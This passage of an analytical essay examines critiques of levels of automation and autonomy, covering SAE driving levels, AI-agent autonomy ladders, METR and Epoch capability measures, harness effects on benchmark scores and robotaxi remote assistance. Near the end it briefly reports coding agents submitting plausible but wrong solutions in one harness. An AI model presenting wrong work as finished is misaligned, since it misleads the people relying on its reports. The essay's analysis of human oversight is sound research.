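The fifth is that levels describe who does which task, while many of the hardest problems involve teamwork. A level can show that the autopilot is steering, but not whether it will warn the crew before it reaches the limit of what it can correct. Such a warning would have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747. The omission is important, though a scale can still be useful without covering everything.

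Their claim that levels are not "human-centered" is the weakest of the seven. They argue that if levels were human-centered, designers would not have to keep repeating that technology should be usable and understandable. This largely repeats the complaint about teamwork, and is a little unfair to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined most of their levels by what the person decides or finds out. Level 6, for example, depends on whether someone has time to stop the machine.

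Finally, they say that levels give designers too little guidance. If a manager asks for "level 5", the programmers know that a person must approve each action, but not what to show that person, how long to wait for an answer, or what to do if none comes. Jamieson and Skraaning offer some evidence for this objection from a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A software architect from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, said that a technical group had been reviewing levels of automation over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, and it comes from opponents of levels, but the drilling engineers had no obvious stake in the academic dispute.

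The case against levels therefore rests mainly on three of the seven objections: levels hide differences between functions, don't form a consistent order, and give designers no guidance. A roadmap that used levels as milestones would have all three problems.

### The defenders' replies

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about levels. David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who had helped develop one of the later ten-level scales, wrote the opening paper. He agreed that predictions based on levels had been imprecise and unreliable, and called for finer-grained models. But he thought levels were handy and that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers, so it would be a mistake to discard them because of these flaws. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the approach was 65 years old, and that the lack of a replacement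 is a poor reason to keep a theory that doesn't predict well, since keeping it discourages people from looking for another.

Wickens (2017) was more confident, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the level of automation as one important design decision among several. Sheridan, who invented the scale, agreed with its critics that it was not a roadmap. Canellas and Haga (2020) report in *Unsafe At Any Level* that he wrote that he had never meant levels as "a prescription for designing automation."

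The defenders' best evidence is a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), which pooled the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if the machine does more of the work, or if it takes over later stages such as choosing and carrying out actions. At higher degrees, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the automation worked normally. But they understood the situation less well, and they did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when machines went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

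Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this result applies to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to those four and compared how well people performed under normal conditions. More automation went with better performance in one study, worse performance in another, and no clear difference in three. The nuclear operators understood the situation better when more of their procedures were automated, the reverse of the lumberjack effect.

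The five studies show that the evidence for the effect in 2018 came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks after a few hours of training. They are too small and too different from one another to show that the effect disappears among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may help predict performance in simple jobs, which is more than the 2013 essay allows.

Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, it gives designers no reason to aim for the next level of autonomy, because it describes what people may lose when a machine takes on more. It does suggest that "more automation" is a meaningful phrase, which critics of automation also assume. The abstract of Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes a "conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of what is going on and less able to take over as engineers make it more autonomous and more reliable.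 Bainbridge's irony about advanced control systems has the same form, and Bradshaw and colleagues themselves write about "highly autonomous" machines. These warnings make sense only if machines can be ranked by autonomy, at least roughly and within one kind of job.

### Why the levels spread: cars

The critics had little effect on the car industry. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, published six levels of driving automation in 2014, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later adopted them. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 the car controls both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car monitors the road itself, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car can drive without that help under set conditions, such as in one city in good weather,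 and a level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

These levels are popular because they specify who has to watch the road and who has to take over if the car can't cope, which matters to lawyers, insurers and buyers. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no equally clear use. Kaber cited the SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the standard was a negotiated simplification. It leaves out automatic emergency braking, for example, although a car that brakes by itself has taken over part of the driving.

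The SAE describes its levels as a classification that "imposes no requirements." It says manufacturers' levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the maker intended a feature to do. A level 4 car could therefore drive badly, because its level describes the role its maker gave it, which is closer to self-directedness than to self-sufficiency. The SAE allows one car to have several features at different levels, so it doesn't assume that a vehicle always operates at one level.

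Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and the military, think the levels are dangerous anyway. They begin with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga object that level 2 leaves the driver whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. The driver has to monitor the car constantly, judge when its automation is inappropriate, and immediately take over all the driving. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

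This is a convincing criticism of cars that drive themselves only most of the time. It is less convincing as a criticism of the levels, because Tesla could have built the same car even if the SAE had never defined them. The levels may have made the design seem more respectable, but the crash is not evidence that they did. The definition of level 2 also explicitly requires the driver to supervise the car at all times.

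The history of self-driving cars is a better test of the myth, because it shows whether companies climbed the levels in order. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, tried a highway system that needed a driver ready to take over. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that in tests four years earlier the company had filmed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The company gave up on that kind of system and worked on cars that need no driver. For Waymo, a middle level was harder to make safe than a higher one, as Bradshaw and colleagues would expect. Other carmakers did add features gradually, so the levels were useful to some as a plan.

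Researchers also want levels so that they can compare systems. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, interprets the 2013 essay as calling discrete levels "meaningless at best, dangerous to entertain at worst", which is somewhat stronger than what it argues. He replies that anyone who distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous systems is already using levels. He also notes that the existing scales apply while engineers are designing or testing a machine, and that an outsider who meets an unfamiliar drone cannot work out its level. He proposes comparing a machine's movements with a table of human ones and counting the differences. He has not tried this on a real machine, and it is unclear why moving like a person should make a machine more or less autonomous.

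### Ladders for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have had even more freedom to choose their own scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based theirs on what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five roles:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user needs | Example from 2025 |
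|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Invoking or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Taking over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something risky | Approving consequential actions | Devin, a programming agent |
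| 5 | Observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The request, model and tools are the same at every level. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms as the user reads. At level 2, the user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. At level 4, the agent finds the articles and chooses the datasets itself, stopping only to do things like get a password or confirm the report's format. At level 5, it produces the whole report alone. The example supports their main argument, that an agent's level is a design decision and not an automatic result of its ability. Zheng and colleagues drew the same distinction when they rated ExxonMobil's agents separately for capability and permission.

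This ladder avoids several of the 2013 objections. Feng and colleagues built it around people, and at levels 2 and 3 they focus mostly on teamwork, such as how a user and an agent hand work back and forth. Users and agents can work on different tasks at the same time. The paper gives designers some guidance by specifying the controls each level requires, though it also lists unsolved problems for each level, such as how to stop users from approving everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues also don't treat the levels as a roadmap, since they deny that a more autonomous agent is simply a better one.

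The ladder works less well when an agent's autonomy differs between functions. A company might let an agent edit documents freely but require approval for every payment, so the agent would be near level 5 for editing and level 1 for paying. The order of the levels isn't entirely stable either, because users of a level 4 agent can choose which actions need their approval. A user who chose all of them would have something much like a level 1 agent.

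These problems matter because Feng and colleagues want outside organizations to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one version of the agent in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. This sensibly answers the objection about context. But the document-editing agent's certificate would have to state a single maximum high enough for editing, so it would not show the restriction on payments.

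Their proposed test for these certificates brings back the confusion they were trying to avoid. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user, and rates it level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it doesn't, a user gives it more help each round, starting with simple approvals, until it passes, and its level depends on how much help it needed.

This test mostly measures what an agent can do unaided, or its self-sufficiency. But an agent may fail the first round because it lacks skill or because its developers told it to wait for permission, and it would get the same score either way. An incompetent agent whose developers gave users no way to intervene is at level 5 by design, but it would fail the first round and couldn't receive help in the later ones. The test would be more useful if testers recorded why an agent stopped as well as how much help it needed.

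A survey from September 2026 suggests that the field is no closer to agreeing on one scale. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The survey describes four ladders of autonomy, and each puts something different in order:

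- Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE's driving levels, and rank agents by how many tasks they can do without oversight.
- Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank the role of the AI, from a tool to an independent agent.
- Feng and colleagues rank the role of the user.
- The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has four levels based on whether a person decides, approves, can step in, or has no part in an action.

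The same agent can be at different levels on different scales. One that works with a person as an equal is at level 3 for Morris and colleagues and at level 2 for Feng and colleagues. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already listed two systems at level 5, the highest on their scale. Both statements can be true, because Feng and colleagues' level 5 only requires an agent to work without its user, and it may do so on a narrow task inside a simulated world.

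Lassiter and Bent also found that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, sets of scored test tasks. They agree with Feng and colleagues that such benchmarks are not enough. The survey includes one direct measure of independence, how often a supervisor has to step in, but lists it under safety.

### Measuring capability with one number

Two widely used measures put AI models on a single ordered scale, and at first sight they contradict the 2013 essay. METR's time horizon ranks models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

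P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the highest it had published at that point. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were difficult enough for the model. Models have improved since then and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

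The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses almost the same curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. METR estimates a task's difficulty by timing people on it. Epoch estimates difficulty and capability together from a large table of models' results, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Later models have scored above 150.

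Both numbers measure self-sufficiency. METR's agents work in a test environment where they are free to act and get no human help, so only their ability varies. Epoch's index doesn't measure what an agent is permitted to do. A company could make an agent ask before every action, or remove all its restrictions, without changing the model's published scores. These measures therefore don't justify using levels of autonomy, which are supposed to cover how people and machines share work.

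They do count against the broader claim that nothing about a machine's independence can be put on one scale. The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This is an empirical fact about language models that engineers in 2013 had no reason to expect, since a thermostat, a chess program and a Mars rover had almost no tasks in common. The time horizon has also been useful for planning. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years, and forecasters have used the trend much as the Pentagon's planners hoped to use levels.

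Two of the old objections still apply to these numbers, though less severely. One is that a system's ability varies by function. In 2025 METR compared horizons in several fields and found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon in programming might have had a horizon of about a minute when clicking through web pages.

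The ranking of agents can also change with the success rate required. At a 50 percent success rate, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80 percent, the horizons fell to 27 minutes for Claude and 32 for the OpenAI model. This reversed the ranking, though the margins of error are wide enough that the reversal may be chance. A manager deciding how long to leave an agent alone would care more about the 80 percent figure, or a stricter one, and would also want to know what happens when the agent fails.

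## Why autonomy depends on the whole system and its setting

METR and Epoch test models under standard conditions so that they can compare them. Conditions vary once a machine is in use, and the third and fourth myths concern the consequences. The third myth is that autonomy is a widget, a separate part that a buyer can add to a machine. The fourth is that "autonomous systems" are autonomous in every task and setting.

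Bradshaw and colleagues think the third belief encourages the fourth, but a person can hold either one alone. The owner of a chess program may think its autonomy lies entirely in the software and still know that it can't play poker. An admiral may think a ship's autonomy comes from the whole ship, including its crew and computers, yet expect it to cope with any situation.

### Is autonomy a component?

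The Defense Science Board task force complained that most definitions treat autonomy as a discrete component rather than as a capability of a larger system that combines human and machine abilities. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and deny that autonomy is a discrete property even of the work system. They call it "an idealized characterization of observed or anticipated interactions" between the machine, the work and the situation.

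On this view, nobody can say how autonomous a self-driving kit for trucks is by looking at the kit alone. The same kit might run all day unattended in a fenced quarry but need help from a person every few minutes in a city center.

The 2013 argument that autonomy depends on the whole system and its setting is convincing but of limited use to a buyer. A car's stopping distance depends on the road, the tires and the driver as well as the brakes, but better brakes can still shorten it. Autonomy could likewise depend on many things and come mostly from one component. Only measurement can show how much a component contributes, and the 2013 essay contains no measurements.

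Some writers do locate autonomy in the machine. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines it as an agent's ability to achieve its goals without human intervention while adapting to changes around it. He divides this ability into five functions: perceiving, modeling the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adjusting its behavior through learning. Engineers make a machine more autonomous by giving it a function that a person used to perform. Each function is a module in his design, so autonomy is to some extent a set of parts.

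Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, take a position between these two. They criticize "sociotechnical blindness", which is overlooking the people who design, run and maintain AI, and they define an AI system as the program together with those people and their institutions. But they reserve the word "autonomy" for the program or robot, which is autonomous to the extent that it decides what to do while running, based on the conditions it meets and without human intervention. In their example, a share-trading program finds two equally good companies. One version asks its user which to buy, and another picks the first in alphabetical order. The second version is more autonomous, although it has no more information about shares than the first.

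Much of this disagreement is about whether "autonomous" should describe the program or the whole system, including its people. Johnson and Verdicchio agree with Bradshaw and colleagues that the people matter, but still find it useful to call one program more autonomous than another. In practice, a buyer may pay for the program and overlook the rest of the system. That a single combat air patrol required 170 people suggests the armed services had done so.

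### The thermostat and the Navy SEAL

Bradshaw and colleagues counter the fourth myth by arguing that almost any machine can seem autonomous if its task is small enough. A home thermostat shows "an admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness because its task is so limited, but its makers did not design it to work outdoors in Antarctica.

A Navy SEAL's work requires human knowledge and judgment, and most people would call him highly autonomous. He still relies on teammates for things one person can't do, and the team relies on the wider mission and on other units nearby.

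The thermostat shows that competence has limits, but the SEAL depends on other people even in the job he trained for, so his case supports the argument about widgets better than the argument about scope. It also shows how strict the essay's standard is, because if relying on others means a SEAL isn't autonomous, then nobody is. Bradshaw and colleagues accept this when they call "autonomous system" a misnomer.

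Speakers can use "autonomous" the way jewelers use "waterproof", as long as they state the conditions. The sea would crush a waterproof watch at a sufficient depth, but the label misleads no one if it gives the depth. Sifakis has a different reason for calling the thermostat automated rather than autonomous. It switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another, always for the same goal, and its readings need no interpretation.

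### The competence envelope

A description of a machine as autonomous should specify its competence envelope, the range of circumstances in which it performs as its designers intended. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that software may perform "gloriously without supervision" inside its envelope and fail miserably outside it.

In his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility*, Woods describes brittleness as a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries. A car is brittle in this sense if it steers perfectly until its camera loses the lane markings, and then swerves without warning. By contrast, a car whose stopping distance grows steadily as the rain gets heavier gives its driver some warning.

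In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define robustness in a way that makes the envelope more exact. A property of a system is robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances, so the engineer has to specify the system, the property and the disturbances. A thermostat may keep a room within a degree of its setting when someone opens a door, but not when the boiler breaks. An engineer who calls the thermostat robust therefore needs to name the disturbance, just as one who calls it autonomous needs to name the task.

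David Alderson and John Doyle also argue that the mechanisms that protect a system against expected disturbances create new weaknesses. Their example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A software error crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch. Control passed to the backup, which had failed moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4, and the new rocket didn't need it at that stage of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against a broken computer, but not against a mistake that both computers shared. The case also counts against treating software as a widget, since the code had worked in the earlier rocket.

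### Doyle's Catch

Developers can easily miss the limits of what a system can handle, because they choose the conditions of their own demonstrations. Alderson and Doyle remarked that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if conditions are ideal enough. Woods took up the remark in a 2016 paper and named the problem Doyle's Catch. The encyclopedia article *Doyle's catch* quotes him as saying that the real world is far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to "close the gap between demonstration and the real thing."

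Suppose a delivery robot completes 100 out of 100 trips across a dry, empty campus. Its makers have learned a lot about how it performs in those conditions, but almost nothing about how it would handle ice. They may also think the robot is nearly finished when much of the work remains. According to Alderson and Doyle, making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work across real variations in scale, surroundings and parts.

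Woods says he has been pointing to brittleness since 1987, and that others have played it down, hoping the next advance in AI or control theory would avoid it. In his lecture, he cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy supply as examples. These were failures of large organizations and infrastructure, so they show that brittleness is common in complex systems but are weaker evidence about any particular kind of software.

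*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) applies the argument directly to AI agents. Woods borrows the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but can't detect that the world has changed. Woods adds that AI developers overestimate the competence of their algorithms and underestimate how many surprises those algorithms will meet.

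Doyle's Catch is a sound warning that a machine can succeed in a demonstration and still fail in real use. It doesn't predict how large the gap between demonstration and real use will be, or imply that the gap can't be closed. A company can keep testing its machine on the streets where it will work and refuse to deploy it anywhere else.

### Three readings of "full autonomy"

Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that full autonomy, in the simplistic sense people usually mean, is "barely possible." How much they have proved depends on what people mean by it.

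If full autonomy means competence everywhere, "The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" is right almost by definition that no system has it. But the claim rules out very little, since an engineer can agree with it and still build a driverless taxi.

Full autonomy can also mean that a machine needs no human help within a bounded task. Sifakis uses the phrase in roughly this way, for a machine that performs all five of his functions itself. Evidence can test the essay's case against full autonomy in this sense, and the thermostat is already a counterexample to any claim that no machine has it. For harder tasks, whether a machine is fully autonomous depends on what counts as help. A self-driving taxi may still need someone to charge it, clean it and give it guidance when a road is blocked.

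On the remaining reading, a fully autonomous machine is one that no person has authority over, so nobody may stop it or change its orders. This has little to do with competence. A computer worm that copies itself between machines may do only one thing, and do it badly, yet its author may be unable to recall it, while a very capable Mars rover stops when NASA tells it to. When the Defense Science Board task force wrote that people supervise all machines to some degree, it was describing an arrangement that people had made and could abandon.

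The essay mixes these three senses when, under the fifth myth, it describes full autonomy as "complete independence and self-sufficiency." It argues that no entity is competent in every situation, but a machine could fall short of that and still do one difficult job without help.

### One model in several harnesses

With AI agents, an experimenter can keep one component fixed and change what surrounds it, which is a direct test of the third myth. The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ended up with such a test in late 2025. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. To compare models fairly, the team had run them in a standard harness called CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several of Anthropic's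 models in Claude Code, the company's own harness. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in one harness and the worst in the other. The test has only 45 tasks and most scores come from a single run, so the nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 amounts to four tasks and could be chance. The 36-point rise for Opus 4.5 amounts to 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Opus 4.5 also cost less in the harness where it did better. The team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the full test at about $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. In a third harness, built for general use, the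 same model scored 33 percent.

The Princeton team wasn't sure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either way, the team now doubted its assumption that it could compare models fairly by running them in the same harness.

Even the grading affected the score. When the team checked the failures by hand, it found that the automatic grader had rejected eight correct answers and that one task was impossible because a web address no longer worked. Correcting these errors raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 percent.

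Newer models' scores also vary with the software they run in. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8 percent in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and at 7.9 percent in ChatGPT. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 7.9 percent in Claude Code. Astra therefore looks twice as good as Fable 5.1 if only its Codex result is considered, but no better if only its ChatGPT result is, though the gap between Astra's two scores is about eight tasks.

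Other experiments have found that the harness affects success much less. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. They kept the instructions nearly identical but let each harness keep its own tools and way of managing what the model reads.

| Harness | Qwen: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
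|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers pay by the token. With Qwen, the harnesses' success rates differed by no more than two points, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. The largest difference, eight points with MiniMax, is a borderline result. Token use differed about fortyfold. Vats and Golev think this is mainly because OpenCode gives the model far more text to read at each step, though they allow that the harnesses may also count tokens differently. The choice of harness therefore matters a great deal for cost here, even if a leaderboard of success rates makes it look unimportant.

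### How much the model explains

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to work out how much of an agent's ability comes from each part ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Okan Bulut, who studies educational measurement at the University of Alberta, adapted a method from school testing. He treats agents as pupils and tasks as exam questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + model + harness + pair − difficulty

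Here p is the probability that an agent solves a task. The model and harness terms are what the model and the harness each contribute in every combination. The pair term is whatever remains for a particular combination, for instance because a harness suits one model. It also includes chance and unrecorded differences between runs.

Researchers can't separate the effects of a model and a harness that have only appeared together. This was a serious problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, where 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. Bulut therefore gives most weight to the runs in which models and harnesses overlap. In those runs, the model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in ability, the harness for 14 percent and their pairing for 5 percent. In the overlapping runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the shares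 were 91, 5 and 4 percent.

The SWE-bench estimate relies on only ten models and ten harnesses, and the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The teams that submitted results also chose their own combinations, so the shares don't show what would happen if someone swapped one part. Individual cases can differ from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, in a harness from the software company EPAM, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 26 percent in that harness, compared with 38 or 39 percent in two others.

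Across 642 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explained 2.7 percent of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the harness 0.3 percent, and the task 32 percent. The model's share is nine times the harness's, which is consistent with Bulut's ratios of about 6 to 1 and 18 to 1 for overlapping runs. The percentages differ from Bulut's because they are shares of the variation in individual successes and failures, including luck and task difficulty, while his are shares of the variation in agents' ability after he has removed difficulty.

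These ratios also depend on which models the researchers include. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their success rates range from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Models improved so quickly over those three years that the choice of model was bound to explain most of the difference. The best models available at any one time differ much less, so the harness may matter relatively more to a manager choosing among them.

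The third myth is therefore partly true of these agents. A better model usually makes a better agent, and Bradshaw and colleagues never suggest that one component could contribute so much. They are right, though, that the component doesn't determine the result by itself. The experiments also leave out most of the work system, because no person helps, interrupts or approves anything in them. Anthropic's researchers studied agents in actual use and concluded that the model, the user and the product "co-construct" autonomy.

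The task's 32 percent share, the largest of the three, supports the fourth myth's critics more directly. A prediction of whether an agent will succeed should therefore start with what it has to do. Small features of the setting can matter too. Two of the harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gave agents a different copy of Node, a common program, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt part of the software with its own copy, and the grader crashed.

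### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the best test of whether a machine can do one difficult, bounded job without human help. Their companies set the bounds in advance by defining an operational design domain, which can specify districts, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The University of York's *Robust and resilient* (2020) explains that the safety requirements for a self-driving car depend on the domain its developer chooses. For example, a car that will never leave a desert suburb does not need a plan for snow.

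The operational design domain that a company declares may not match the car's competence envelope, which is what the car can do. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights. Such a scene is rare but could occur on any ordinary street in the domain, so the company can't exclude it by redrawing a map. The car has to cope with it or detect that it can't.

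When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it may request information from a remote assistance worker. The software can use the worker's advice or reject it. These workers do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. A special team in the United States deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions.

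Practice differs between companies:

- Waymo told Congress that it does not drive its cars remotely. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had done so only in training.
- Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told Senator Markey's office that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.
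- Tesla acknowledged that remote workers occasionally pilot its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. TechYes quotes the company's explanation that this is a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies, and his office said their answers showed a patchwork of safety practices. He also complained that companies would not disclose how often remote workers intervene.

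How often a car asks for help is the missing number that matters most for the fourth myth, and staffing reveals little about it. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If a typical request took one minute, 70 workers could answer 4,200 an hour, which is more than one for every ride. The published figures could therefore fit cars that ask for help on every trip or hardly ever.

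Waymo's cars are fully autonomous within a bounded task if "help" means a person driving. If it also includes a person answering a question, they are fully autonomous only on trips where that isn't needed. Either way, the cars now do a job that few people in 2013 would have left to a machine, mostly without anyone watching. People keep authority over the cars because the company still sets their limits and can call them back.

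A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked intersections, and the company suspended its service. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo explained that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this first, and that so many had asked at once that the answers came slowly. An engineer who tested only the car might never have found this problem, which involved the remote staff and hundreds of signals failing at once.

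Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, makes a related point in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. He regards stopping at a dead traffic light as the minimum. If 98 percent of cars handle a widespread outage correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 cars in trouble at once. Cars that share software may all make the same mistake, as the two computers on the Ariane 5 did, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. However, blocking a road is less serious than hitting someone, and the outage is not evidence of how often robotaxis crash.

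### Models without a predefined task

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that in most cases a machine's abilities are relative to "a set of fixed tasks and goals", and that its competence envelope reflects its designer's intent. Both statements fit the thermostat and, for the most part, the robotaxi, but they fit language models much less well. NASA's engineers had Claude plan drives on Mars and used its routes, although Anthropic did not build it for that job. Researchers now routinely test one agent on work from many professions, which they would not have done with a chess program or a Mars rover. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by researchers at Berkeley, has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, according to Snorkel AI.

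A user can describe a task that no developer thought of and often get a good result, which overturns the claim that machines can be competent only at predefined tasks. Developers do still prepare their models for some kinds of work. The Princeton team, for example, guessed that Anthropic had tuned its models for Claude Code.

It does not refute the more basic claim that competence varies with the situation. The best agent that Snorkel AI lists for spreadsheet modeling fails more than four times out of five, although other, older agents can reproduce most of the results in CORE-Bench. METR found a similarly large gap between agents' ability to program and their ability to operate a computer through its screen. A general-purpose model is competent in a much wider range of situations than a thermostat, but that range is still limited.

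A language model's limits are also harder to find than a thermostat's. A thermostat's maker chose its temperature range and can print it on the box. Nobody chose the limits of a language model, so people have to discover them by testing, and Doyle's Catch applies because the tests can be easier than real use. The Princeton team, for example, left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run, and asked for particular results instead of whole papers. It warned that reproducing research in practice might be harder than one would expect from its 95 percent result.

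A machine with unknown limits would be less dangerous if it stopped when it reached them, but Woods doubts that machines can detect when their model of the world no longer fits. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask for clarification, which suggests that an agent can detect at least some of its own uncertainty. Vats and Golev's experiment suggests that the harness also matters. In OpenHands-SDK, one model submitted a plausible but wrong solution on 6 of the 50 tasks, and the other did so on 8. By Vats and Golev's classification, neither model did this in Goose or OpenCode. In Goose, they more often gave up when they were stuck. Two models and 50 tasks are not much evidence, but a company that wants its agent to stop when it is stuck might do better to change the harness than to wait for the next model.

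## Whether highly capable machines still need human collaborators

The fifth myth is that machines will no longer need people to help them when they get stuck once they reach full autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues think people and machines will still have to collaborate, but they only partly explain why. They define full autonomy here as complete independence. By that definition a fully autonomous machine needs no help, so the supposed myth is trivially true. Their argument makes sense only if collaboration does something besides helping the machine.

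### The premises

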